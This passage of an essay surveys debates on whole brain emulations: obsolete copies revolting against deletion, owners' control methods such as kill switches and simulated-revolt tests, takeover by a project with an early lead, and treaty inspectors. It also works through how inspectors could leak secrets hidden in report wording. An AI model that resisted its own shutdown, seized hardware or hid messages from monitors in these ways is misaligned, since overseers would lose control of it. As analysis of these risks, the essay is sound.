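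People who would all gain from a revolt often fail to start one, because each waits for someone else to take the risk. The Alices might find it easier to start one, since each can judge from her own feelings how ready the others are. Threats would hardly deter them, because Google is going to delete them anyway. But their similarity could also hold them back. An Alice who hesitates will suspect that a million others are hesitating too, which is the spreading doubt Hofstadter described. And if Google secretly offers to keep the first thousand Alices who inform on the rest, far more than a thousand may do so if the population is self-concerned.

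Shulman suggests that the Alices could recruit other emulations who expect to lose their own places. Accountants whose training covers a rule that is about to change would be natural allies. The Bobs gain from the Alices' eviction for now, but they will be in the same position when the next language arrives. But the Alices would have no inside knowledge of the accountants, and Google could promise to keep the accountants on if they stayed out of it. So an alliance would need the same bargaining and guarantees as any deal between strangers. The Alices' trust in each other would mainly help them organise first.

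### Hanson's six ways to avoid revolts

Hanson replied the next day, in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*, that his scenario did not require unusually obedient personalities. In poor cultures, he wrote, people with ordinary personalities have accepted genocide, mass slavery, the starvation of the poor, and the killing of unproductive slaves and old people. The vast majority of those cultures were not totalitarian. He considers modern attitudes to death a luxury of wealth, and expects emulations could learn to accept death when their time came.

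This history is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it shows that societies accepted these deaths, not that the victims did. The victims were also often weak, scattered or outnumbered, whereas the Alices are millions of skilled workers in one place with the same deadline.

Hanson also defended the arrangement as a bargain. He told Shulman that possible people, if they could negotiate, would prefer the chance of a short life to no life at all. Shulman answered that possible people can't take part in current deals. This objection applies less to emulations, because Alice can agree to the terms before anyone copies her. But by the time of the eviction, the Alices have already had the lives they bargained for, so a self-concerned Alice gains nothing more by keeping her side of the deal.

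Hanson expects lenders to foresee the problem. They might have to guarantee each emulation a minimum retirement, perhaps an unlimited life in a cheap, slow virtual reality. This would give the Alices something to lose. Suppose an Alice values slow retirement a fifth as much as keeping her job, and rebels who fail get nothing. She should then revolt only if she thinks the chance of success is above 20 percent, whereas without the guarantee any chance is worth taking. At a thousandth of human speed, retirement would cost about a tenth of a cent an hour, so a million retired Alices would cost $1,000 an hour, compared with $1 million for the Bobs who replaced them. But the retirees accumulate, and after a hundred such replacements they would add 10 percent to the cost of hardware, enough to put a firm out of business in this economy.

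Hanson accordingly thinks that cultures able to avoid such guarantees, while rarely suffering revolts, would have a substantial advantage. He listed six ways to do it without slavery:

1. Fit bodies with hardware, like the trackers in cars, that can locate and disable the ones due for repossession.
2. Introduce better versions slowly, so that rebels have trouble coordinating their timing.
3. Avoid putting copies that will become obsolete at similar times on nearby hardware.
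4. Prefer clans whose members have several kinds of training, so that the clan doesn't end when one kind becomes obsolete.
5. Train emulations that have no history of revolting, even in virtual-reality simulations of a revolt.
6. Let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and pull the plug.

He didn't know which would work best, but he was willing to bet that something would.

Staggering the evictions, spreading out the copies and varying their training would all make the Alices less united by a common fate. If Google evicts 1 percent of a million Alices each week, only 10,000 face immediate eviction at a time. But the others can see what is coming, and Google has to keep using outdated programmers for nearly two years. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a competitor that evicts everyone at once would have much lower costs.

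Simulated revolts might work better, because the Alices are so alike. Google could start an Alice from a saved state, tell her about the eviction, and watch what she plans. The others will probably plan the same thing. Remote switches seem less reliable against programmers, who may well maintain the system that controls the switches. Making a copy the landlord works best if the sceptics are right about copies. An Alice who owns the server farm and wants her rent will recognise her tenants' excuses, but if she is fond of them, she may refuse to evict them.

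### The dilemma about control

Shulman agreed that such methods could work, and had already discussed tracking hardware and tests for rebelliousness himself. But he thought their success would create another danger. If owners can get whole lineages to submit to deletion, even though most of the population expects the same fate, then somebody could use that control to build an obedient force and take over the world. Hanson therefore has to accept either that the emulations are likely to seize their owners' wealth, or that control over them is strong enough to make a world takeover possible. Shulman asked him how likely a secret government project would be to succeed at this with a six-month lead, which amounts to five centuries of thinking time at a thousand times human speed.

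Hanson was unpersuaded. He noted that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check whether applicants have a peaceful work history, and neither practice seemed to him nearly enough to create a totalitarian world. He compared the worry to fears that reduced privacy on the internet would lead to a totalitarian United States. Shulman said he had a detailed model in mind, but it would take several posts to discuss properly.

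Some of Hanson's methods would be much more useful to a conqueror than others. Staggered evictions keep workers from uniting, but they don't make anyone fight for a ruler. A switch can stop a disobedient soldier only after somebody notices the disobedience. Tests that select people who never rebel would be more useful, although people chosen for their peacefulness may make poor soldiers. A conqueror would most want many minds who will follow any order, and Hanson denies that his economy needs such minds. Shulman's dilemma is therefore serious only if the milder methods fail to prevent revolts.

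### A war that kills nine in ten of the attackers

Shulman's 2010 paper applies the difference between self-concerned emulations and superorganisms to war. He imagines two powers, one populated by superorganisms and the other by self-concerned individuals, both with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first completely destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death, so even victory would be a disaster for them. The superorganisms could replace their dead as they built new hardware from the spoils of war, and Shulman thinks they would regard the loss as no worse than everyday deletion and replacement.

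A population that falls to a tenth of its size has to double about 3.3 times to recover. That takes 13 weeks if the economy doubles every four weeks, but 66 years if it doubles every twenty years. The example therefore depends on fast growth as well as on a willingness to die.

Fast growth lets the attacker recover from the war in 13 weeks, but it would have grown tenfold in that time had it stayed at peace, so it ends up a tenth of the size it could have been. The attack makes sense if the rival was dangerous, or if growth will soon reach a limit, such as the supply of land or energy. Near such a limit, a 13-week delay matters little, and the attacker gets all the resources instead of half.

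Recovery in 13 weeks also requires whatever survives to grow as fast as before. If retaliation destroyed the chip factories and power stations, each doubling might take forty weeks, and recovery would take two and a half years. Captured hardware could speed up recovery. If the two sides were the same size before the war and 30 percent of the victim's machines survived, the attacker would return to 40 percent of its former size as soon as it took them over, and would need only 1.3 more doublings. But the strike Shulman describes completely destroys the other side, so it is unclear how much there would be to capture. A further problem would be a third power. If it had matched the attacker before the war, it would now be ten times as large, and it would have just seen the attacker destroy a rival.

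Shulman assumes that victory is certain. Suppose instead that the strike succeeds with probability *s*, that failure destroys the attacker, and that the attacker would have half the resources in peace and all of them after a victory. A superorganism that values every unit of resources equally should then attack if *s* is above 50 percent. If it values the second half only a quarter as much as the first, *s* has to be above 80 percent. Members who don't mind dying individually may still care a great deal about the group's survival, so they would have reason to be cautious about attacking.

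*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of superintelligent AI by the policy institute IAPS, gives reasons to think that disarming a nuclear power would be hard even for such an AI. The target can disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Tiny drones sent to block its missile launchers would probably miss some, which could leave dozens of warheads active. In Shulman's example, stronger retaliation would lengthen the attackers' recovery but not necessarily prevent it. They would need 27 weeks to recover if it killed 99 percent of them, and 40 weeks if it killed 99.9 percent. They could not recover if it also destroyed their saved states, or all the machines that could run them.

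Emulations would also be unusually hard to wipe out. The victim could hide saved states of its people underground or abroad, with a few machines to run them, and the attacker could never be sure it had found every hiding place. If a thousandth of the victim's population survived this way and found enough hardware to run more copies, it could return to its former size in ten doublings, or forty weeks.

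Backups would help self-concerned emulations too. Hanson's emulations would have archive copies only minutes old, so they would not need to fear death, though he says they would still fear the destruction of war. Someone who regards restoration from a distant backup as survival would lose perhaps five minutes of memory and then wait up to 13 weeks for a machine, which is unpleasant but much less bad than a 90 percent chance of death. The superorganisms would still find it easier to decide whom to restart first, since their members wouldn't fight over places in the queue.

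A self-concerned power without backups can still work out that the rival superorganisms have little to fear from a war. All its people die if they wait and the superorganisms attack, but 90 percent die if they strike first. To maximise their chance of survival, they should strike only if they think an attack is more than 90 percent likely. Otherwise they would do better to disperse, hide copies or give the superorganisms what they want. Because the superorganisms are willing to accept casualties, they might therefore gain more by threatening war than by fighting one.

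### When computing power is easy to steal

Emulations might find it more profitable to take over their rivals' computers than to bomb them. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) closely link the risks of emulation to the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can generally enforce their property rights in computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between human powers if computing time is easy to steal.

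Stolen computers would be more valuable to an emulation than to a thief today, because she could fill them with copies of herself, who could then help steal more. In Open Philanthropy's interview notes, *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley points out that a billionaire who is a bad leader will probably build an unsuccessful organisation. An emulation could avoid much of this problem, because her copies would share her goal and need less management. He thinks a thousand times the resources could give her a thousand times the capacity. Hanson would presumably expect less, since copies with the same goal can still get in each other's way. Eckersley also warns that emulations who have reason to fear a competing group may have an incentive to attack it first, and that such attacks may escalate in unexpected ways.

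A small fear of being attacked could be enough to make a group attack first. Suppose two groups have 100 machines each, and trade between them is worth another 10 machines to each. A group that attacks first ends up with the equivalent of 105 machines after the damage, and its victim with 40. Both prefer peace, which gives each of them 110. But if one group thinks there is a chance *p* that the other is about to attack, it can expect an average of 110 − 70*p* machines if it waits. When *p* is above about 7 percent, that is less than 105, so the group does better to attack.

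With strong security, an attacker might steal only a few machines and lose the benefits of trade, ending up with 95, while the victim keeps 98. A group would then do better to wait even if it knew the other would attack.

Where security is weak, defensive measures can look like preparations for an attack. If a group starts 100,000 copies of its best security expert to look for holes in its own systems, those copies could also break into its neighbour's, and the neighbour can't easily tell which they are doing. Trust within the group makes this worse. A government planning a surprise attack ordinarily has to worry that somebody will leak the plan, but a million copies who trust each other might keep it secret, so a lack of leaks wouldn't show the neighbour that it was safe.

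The Alices' fate also depends on computer security. Google can enforce its ownership of the server farm only if it can shut the Alices out of the machines. If it can't, the Alices can stay without paying, but other groups may be able to take the machines from them.

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might also help, since there would then be more emulations at the start. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software because people may be able to keep the computers secure. They warn that openness may make emulation more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure.

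But security against other emulations may not be enough. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the Orion's Arm science-fiction project, one participant argued that if highly competent non-human AI arrives first, it could probably hack or enslave an upload fairly easily. Defenders could use such AI too, so its arrival wouldn't determine which side had the advantage.

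### Whether loyalty breeds hostility

Conflict can arise in these examples without anyone hating outsiders. The Alices want to keep their machines, and a frightened group attacks because it expects to be attacked. Conflict would be even more likely if loyalty to one's own group tended to make people want to harm outsiders.

The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999) that trust within a group need not lead to conflict with other groups, and that much discrimination comes from favouring one's own group without any hostility towards others. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) tested the two motives separately in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*. They divided people into groups and gave each person some money to keep or contribute to either of two pools. One pool helped the person's own group.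 The other did that and also took money from a rival group. Almost all contributions went to the harmless pool. When members could talk among themselves beforehand, they gave more to help their own group but did no more harm to the other.

Copies competing for scarce hardware would often be unable to help their own group without harming another. If one copy of Alice helps another keep a machine, a copy of Bob has to go without it. The Southampton programs were in a similar position, since in a ranked tournament lowering a rival's score could be as useful as raising one's own.

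Hostility might also spread because it helps groups win. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated groups under conditions that early humans probably faced. Neither generosity towards group members nor hostility towards outsiders could succeed on its own, but the two could evolve together because hostility led to wars and groups with both traits were more likely to win them. Eckersley lists selection for aggressiveness among the risks of emulation. The strength of this selection would depend on how often attacks succeed, so better computer security might make emulations less aggressive over time as well as better protected.

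Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* collects predictions about emulations' values, many from Hanson's book. Those relevant to war are mixed. Most emulations would be at least middle-aged, and 50-year-olds tend to support war less than younger people do. Employers would choose intelligent people, who tend to favour trade with foreigners. But poverty might bring back the values of farming societies, with more patriotism and self-sacrifice and less concern about violence towards foreigners.

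Oesterheld also cites Gilead and Liberman (2014), who found that making people think about caregiving increased their bias against outsiders who posed a threat. He suggests that emulations might be more compassionate because most would have no children. A clan whose members cared for each other like parents could lose that benefit. These arguments generalise from humans to a very different society. Oesterheld, who also applies them to other civilisations, thinks they should shift probabilities by only a few percentage points.

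Hanson's mixed teams would give clans a practical reason to avoid war. If most teams included an Alice, a John and a Mary, a war between the Alices and the Johns would divide nearly every workplace and set each Alice against one of her closest friends. Clans with different skills would also lose each other as customers. The Alices and the Bobs have much less reason to avoid war, because they do the same job and rarely need to hire each other. They could still agree, before either side knew whose language would win, that the winners would pay for the losers' slow retirement. If the Bobs won, each could support one Alice for a tenth of a cent an hour, a thousandth of what he spends on his own hardware.

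## One ruling group, many rivals, or a treaty

Competition between copy-clades could end with one group ruling the rest, a lasting balance among many groups (which Bostrom calls a multipolar outcome), or a treaty that limits what any of them may do. The result depends largely on how long a leader can stay ahead and whether groups become harder to hold together as they grow.

### A head start in emulation research

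A single group could begin to take power before any rival copy-clades exist. In the 2008 blog post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman imagines a billion-dollar project with thousands of staff that gets an emulation to run for less than a skilled engineer's wages. The project can then copy its own engineers instead of hiring more. The copies already know the design and can think faster than humans, so only computing hardware limits further research.

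Shulman describes the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years the project has spent improving emulations. The hardware base is *h*, and the efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate *h* × *e*. More knowledge makes the software more efficient, so *e* increases with *s*, and research speeds up later research.

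Suppose a project has spent 10,000 researcher-years, and its hardware runs 1,000 emulated researchers. If it upgrades its software only when its knowledge has doubled, the first doubling takes ten years. What happens next depends on how much the upgrade helps:

- If efficiency doubles too, 2,000 researchers do the next 20,000 researcher-years in another ten years, and growth stays steady.
- If efficiency rises by only 41 percent, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before, and ten doublings take about 750 years.
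- If efficiency quadruples, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and on paper the whole endless series is over within 20 years.

With a thousand times the hardware, everything happens a thousand times faster. Even in the slow case, the project gets through ten doublings in nine months and ends up with software 32 times as efficient. Shulman's explosion therefore requires a great deal of hardware at the right moment and enough improvements left to find, but it doesn't require research to get easier. Hanson expected gains to be easy for several orders of magnitude and then quickly become hard.

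A government could give its project a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies at human speed. Shulman thinks it absurd to expect a government to leave a private firm alone with such a discovery. If a government did, the firm could sell music, games and books made by sped-up emulations without revealing who made them. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms, and prove its success by producing complex original writing on request, almost instantly.

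Hanson replied that a firm that is good at making emulations is not necessarily good at making them cheaper, and that anyone with money can invest in research. He also argued that using emulations for internal research has an opportunity cost. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and could earn $100 an hour from an outside client. An hour of internal research then costs the project the $100 it could have earned, which is what a rival pays for a human engineer. Shulman answered that the project would lose sole control of the technology if it sold emulations, so it should keep improving them privately. The $100 rate would also fall if the project offered a million engineers at once. Hanson's objection is strong if the project has a few hundred emulations to rent out, but much weaker if it has millions.

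The economist James Miller objected that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman replied that lenders have to expect repayment, and that nobody could enforce a debt against a firm that had succeeded in an intelligence explosion. Money may also come too late, because in Miller's example the rival needs a lot of time to develop a cheap design, and by then a leader with enough hardware could have doubled its knowledge many times.

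Miller's own scenario gives a better reason to doubt a secret lead. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of hardware off-peak for 1,000 hours and run one emulation at perhaps a tenth of human speed. Since computing keeps getting cheaper, everyone would then expect cheap emulations years before they arrived. Miller thinks governments would spend trillions, and that the American and Chinese militaries might each take huge safety risks whatever the other did. Hanson objected that there need not be a race to win, but the leader would have well-funded competitors either way. The argument for an early lead is strongest if the cost falls suddenly, through software that one project keeps secret, and weakest if it falls gradually because everybody's hardware is improving.

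### A state run by copies of one mind

To control a country, a group with a research lead would also need obedient soldiers, police and officials, and rulers have usually had to keep some of these people happy. Shulman's 2010 paper suggests that a government could staff all three services with billions of copies of one tested saved state, and reset them to stop their loyalties from drifting. Despots would then likely have less need to accommodate the wider elite and be harder to overthrow, which Bostrom and Shulman later listed among the dangers of better coordination. Shulman's dilemma about controlling evicted workers leads to the same worry.

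There might even be one such copy for each of the other residents. If a watcher needs as much hardware as the person she watches, half of the country's hardware would be used only for surveillance, and a rival of the same size without watchers would have twice the workforce. Complete surveillance therefore suits a power that has already defeated its rivals. Checking a random 1 percent of residents at any moment would take only about 1 percent as much hardware. Shulman notes that a government could use these methods to ban weapons of mass destruction, limit reproduction, uphold a liberal constitution, or impose permanent totalitarianism. The copies would enforce any of these policies equally efficiently, so the choice among them would depend largely on whose mind was copied and who gave the orders.

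Elections would be a poor safeguard. A participant in *Superintelligence 17*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, observed that once virtual minds can copy themselves cheaply, it will be hard to give everyone a vote and let almost everyone reproduce while also stopping people from buying elections. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run, a candidate who is 5 million votes behind could start 5 million supporters on election morning for $5 million an hour. Requiring voters to have lived in the country for a year would hardly help, because copies who earn a subsistence wage can cover their own running costs while they wait. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society would have to either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

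### Why groups might stop growing

Hanson sees no reason for this to produce a single power. He argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that even if emulations make it easier to share values, groups that do so should become only "a bit larger than they are now". Nations share values much less than firms do, which suggests to him that values become harder to keep close as groups grow.

Suppose shared values save a group 10 cents an hour per member, whatever its size. Keeping the values shared costs 1 cent an hour per member in a group of a thousand, and that cost doubles every time the group grows tenfold. It reaches 8 cents at a million members and 16 cents at 10 million, so groups stop growing somewhere between those sizes. If copying halves the cost at every size, groups can grow ten times as large, stopping between 10 million and 100 million members. A population of a trillion emulations would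 still contain at least 10,000 groups.

Shulman's method could reverse the trend in costs, because a larger group can spread the cost of testing a saved state over more copies. If one state were enough for every job, the calculation would allow the group to cover the world. But a larger group would probably need more specialists, so the disagreement is partly about how many saved states it would have to test. If a group that grows a thousandfold needs only ten times as many states, testing costs per member fall by 99 percent, but they do not fall at all if it needs a thousand times as many.

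The benefits of size may not change smoothly either. Two groups that merge while thousands of others remain still have to defend themselves, and only the merger of the last two groups ends the need for defence. Groups might therefore stay at a middling size for a long time, because each small merger uses more resources than it saves, even though a single worldwide group would save resources for everyone.

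Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a related case for plurality in AI. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they draw on earlier evolutionary transitions to argue that the popular picture of one titanic mind is almost certainly wrong. But a society of many minds can still have one government, so their argument counts more against a single mind than against a single ruler.

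Bostrom regards a singleton as the natural end of a long trend towards larger political units. Grace replied in her notes that the larger units have never replaced the smaller ones. A world government would by default decide only some matters, such as global policy, and individuals may now make more of their own decisions than ever. This is a good objection to a forecast of one ruler who decides everything, but a weaker one to Bostrom's claim, because a singleton could leave nearly everything to others and still control the few things that matter most for competition, such as who may make copies.

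A stable balance might also end for technical reasons. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a second transition, in which emulations develop a more powerful kind of machine intelligence. That would give some group another chance at a decisive lead, even if the copy-clades had been evenly matched until then.

### Inspectors who take nothing home

Groups that can't absorb one another could still agree to limits. Suppose Ann's copies run one country and John's copies run another. Both want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither trusts the other to obey the ban, and neither wants foreign inspectors on its military bases.

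Shulman suggests that teams of Anns and Johns inspect both countries together. Each team would live inside an open source program that protects it from tampering and that both governments can check. All the members would see the same sensor feeds, and each could alert the world without the others' agreement. Messages would be short and public, which would make it hard to hide a code in them. The governments would regularly reset the team to an earlier saved state, so an Ann who had seen John's missile sites would forget them. Hanson's sealed safe uses the same idea on a smaller scale.

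The scheme only requires Ann's government to trust the Anns and John's government to trust the Johns. If copies are loyal to their own side, two states could use the trust within each copy-clade to make an agreement between them work. If the sceptics are right about copies, John's government could bribe the Ann on the team, and she would be no better than a human inspector.

Resetting inspectors would not stop them from leaking secrets through the wording of their reports. If they could choose among sixteen ways of wording an all-clear, each daily report could carry four bits of hidden information, and a team that saw the same 256-bit encryption key every day could leak all of it in 64 days. Each fresh copy could work out from the date which piece to send. Requiring a fixed phrase at a fixed time would prevent most of this leakage. Resets would also make it harder for inspectors to notice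 gradual changes. A factory that added one forbidden machine a week would look normal to somebody who had never seen it before, so the team would need a sealed record of earlier visits, which would itself be worth stealing.

### How a treaty could fail

Someone could sabotage the inspection software before the first inspection. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, cites a 2015 programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in which entrants had to write software for checking nuclear warheads that looked sound to expert readers but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country with that program could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

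Bostrom and Shulman discuss the same problem for what they call treaty bots, artificial minds that two rivals build to enforce an agreement. If the rivals build one together, the more skilled side may hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, which works only if the less skilled side can build a good enough bot. For emulated inspectors, each side could supply its own saved state. This removes part of the problem, but the two sides would still have to agree on the program that houses the team and on the sensors that feed it. If the host country could fake the sensor feeds, even a loyal inspector would report that all was well.

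Detecting violations also helps only if somebody can punish them. Assadi mentions a proposal for environmental treaties under which each country deposits money in advance and loses it if it cheats. Suppose a country would gain $100 billion by cheating undetected, and inspectors have an 80 percent chance of catching it before it gains anything. A deposit of more than $25 billion would then make cheating a loss on average. In an economy that doubles every four weeks, however, the gain from cheating could be 64 times as large after 24 weeks, so the deposit would have to grow as well. Whoever holds the deposits must also be strong enough to keep them.

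The two sides may not reach an agreement. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the stronger one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly and avoid fighting. But this would make the stronger country even stronger, and nothing would stop it from asking for more. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to help much more with enforcing deals than with reaching them. The same seems true of copied inspectors.

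Shulman thinks the protocols could scale up until many superorganisms together formed a singleton. The outcome would then be similar to rule by a single power, except that several lineages would share control under a treaty.

### What competition could remove

Shulman considers such measures because unchecked competition might be worse. When incomes are near subsistence, a group that refuses a risky alteration to its members' minds can lose to one that accepts it. Competition could therefore force everyone to adopt an alteration that raises output, even if it also makes people more likely to go mad or change their values.

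Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways this could end badly. In one, uploads start renting modules to replace parts of their own minds. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts, then a language module to express her thoughts, and finally an executive module to make her decisions. Keeping her whole mind might be pleasant, but it would be inefficient. The economy might eventually consist of highly capable systems that feel nothing. In the other scenario, the workers are still conscious but do only repetitive, intense work, because humour, love, games and friendship no longer bring an economic advantage.

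Bostrom does not claim that either is likely. Roughly human minds might turn out to be the most efficient. Art and jokes might also survive as signals of ability that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, though he suspects that auditors could certify the same abilities with fewer resources. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* asked why men don't already court women with an accountant's report on their wealth and fitness. This is a fair objection, since people don't seem to drop a wasteful display as soon as a more efficient signal exists. But people today have resources to spare, and emulations near subsistence might not.

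People who value leisure could lose out without anyone harming them. Suppose two lineages start at the same size. One doubles every four weeks, while the other spends time on friends and music and doubles only nine times for every ten doublings of the first. After about five years, the leisured lineage makes up only 1 percent of their combined population, although it has been growing the whole time. Bostrom counts even this as a disaster, because the other lineage has taken resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

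He considers two remedies. The first is to prevent people who care only about growth from arising, which he thinks is hopeless because some already exist and would happily copy themselves. The second is to change the incentives, for instance by taxing the rented modules and subsidising whole minds. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its neighbours, and selection would then act between countries. He concludes that only a singleton could control the process, though it need not be a dictatorship. Its possible forms, he says, include a democratic world government, a stable alliance and even a self-enforcing moral code.

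Assadi thinks three things could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a lasting advantage for defenders. As an example of coordination without a ruler, he describes fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who assigned fishing spots by lot, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands had a defensive advantage and kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. A copy-clade with unbreakable computer security might be similarly free to live as it liked, as long as it owned its hardware and energy.

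If competition wins whenever all three are missing, its chance of winning is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone gives a world government a 40 percent chance, strong coordination a 30 percent chance if there is no world government, and a lasting defensive advantage a 20 percent chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34 percent. Assadi offers no estimates himself, but he argues that to dismiss the danger, a person has to be very confident in at least one of the three.

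It is also uncertain how bad a competitive future would be. Millidge (2026) writes in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* that people have almost no idea what a world of trillions of competing AIs would look like, and that it has been explored much less than a world with one dominant AI. Bostrom's scenarios are possibilities to guard against, but nobody has shown that they are the default outcome.

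### Rule that never has to end

A singleton could stop the erosion of values by fixing values in place, including bad ones. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines a community of digital people whose government turns authoritarian. Its leader programs the virtual environment to reset the whole society to an earlier state if anyone is about to take power from him or a different religion becomes dominant. The citizens don't age or die, so no new generation comes along to think differently. Outsiders could still destroy the server, but after a long period of space colonisation it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to.

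Hanson's objection that outdated minds would be ruinously expensive holds only while the ruler has competitors. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues more generally that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. Competition threatens leisure and friendship, but it also puts this kind of tyranny at a disadvantage, and a world that ended competition completely would lose that protection.

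Karnofsky notes that the same software could ensure that no dictator ever takes power, or permanently protect certain human rights. But a society could also make a mistake permanent this way. If the people who wrote the rules had overlooked some group's suffering, each reset would also erase the citizens who had begun to notice it. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially choices that might remove the will to reverse them.

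Even a singleton that controlled only reproduction and a few dangerous technologies would need enormous powers, because it would have to know if somebody was secretly running a million copies in a basement. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to be able to monitor any privately owned computer that could house digital minds. They suggest inspectors who report only whether a crime is taking place and then discard their memories. A later ruler could put the singleton's powers to other uses.

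### Choosing the first people to emulate

If early emulations become the ancestors of armies and governments, the choice of whom to scan matters greatly. Shulman suggests that humanity might do best to select, test and cultivate the first emulations for benevolence, before competition changes them. They could then form superorganisms, and eventually a singleton, whose values stayed closer to human ones.

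In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose criteria for choosing the first person to upload. They expect the first upload to become superintelligent, and compare the choice to deciding what sort of god to have. Their ideal candidate is a volunteer between 21 and 65 who has long been happy with life, dislikes conflict, and is a competent researcher. The candidate should care about honesty and everyone's welfare, and relatively little about power or tradition. They would add a training period like that of NASA's early astronauts, partly so that people with doubts would withdraw in time. They want the global community to make the choice, but not by popular election.

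Some of these criteria may work against each other. Someone who dislikes conflict might be a poor choice to enforce a ban on weapons, and might give in to whoever pushes hardest. Volunteers may also be unusually unsuitable. The *Superintelligence 17* discussion asked readers whether they would agree to be among the first emulations, and suggested one reason to agree was that they might gain a decisive advantage in shaping the future. That prospect would appeal most to the people the criteria are meant to exclude, who would have a strong reason to seem modest in the tests.

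Feygin and her co-authors would bar everyone who works on the project, along with their families, from being scanned, because staff might feel pressured to volunteer and their colleagues could not stay objective. The rule also makes it harder for a staff member to seize power by scanning herself. But Shulman's project grows quickly by copying its own engineers, who already know the design. A project that obeyed the rule would have to train an outsider first, and could lose its lead to one that ignored it.

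The larger objection is that whoever chooses the first emulation gains power over everything its copies later control. The criteria already favour some groups over others, since a preference for people who care little about tradition would exclude candidates whom many religious communities would trust most. A selection committee could also favour someone loyal to its own members, and the public could not easily tell, because the committee would also design the loyalty tests. A government that paid for the project would probably insist on someone patriotic.

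Dividing the choice of whom to scan would reduce this power. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several parts of society jointly supervise any AI security force, and the same principle could apply to scanning. Several countries could each choose a few people, publish the tests, and require copies of different people to work together in any army or police force. How much dividing the choice matters depends on how quickly the first project pulls ahead. If Hanson is right that a thousand clans will compete, employers will soon choose most of the population, and the first person scanned may be famous but have little influence. If the first project gains the early lead Shulman describes, there may be only one choice, and the project's owners could make it before anyone else knows that the technology works.
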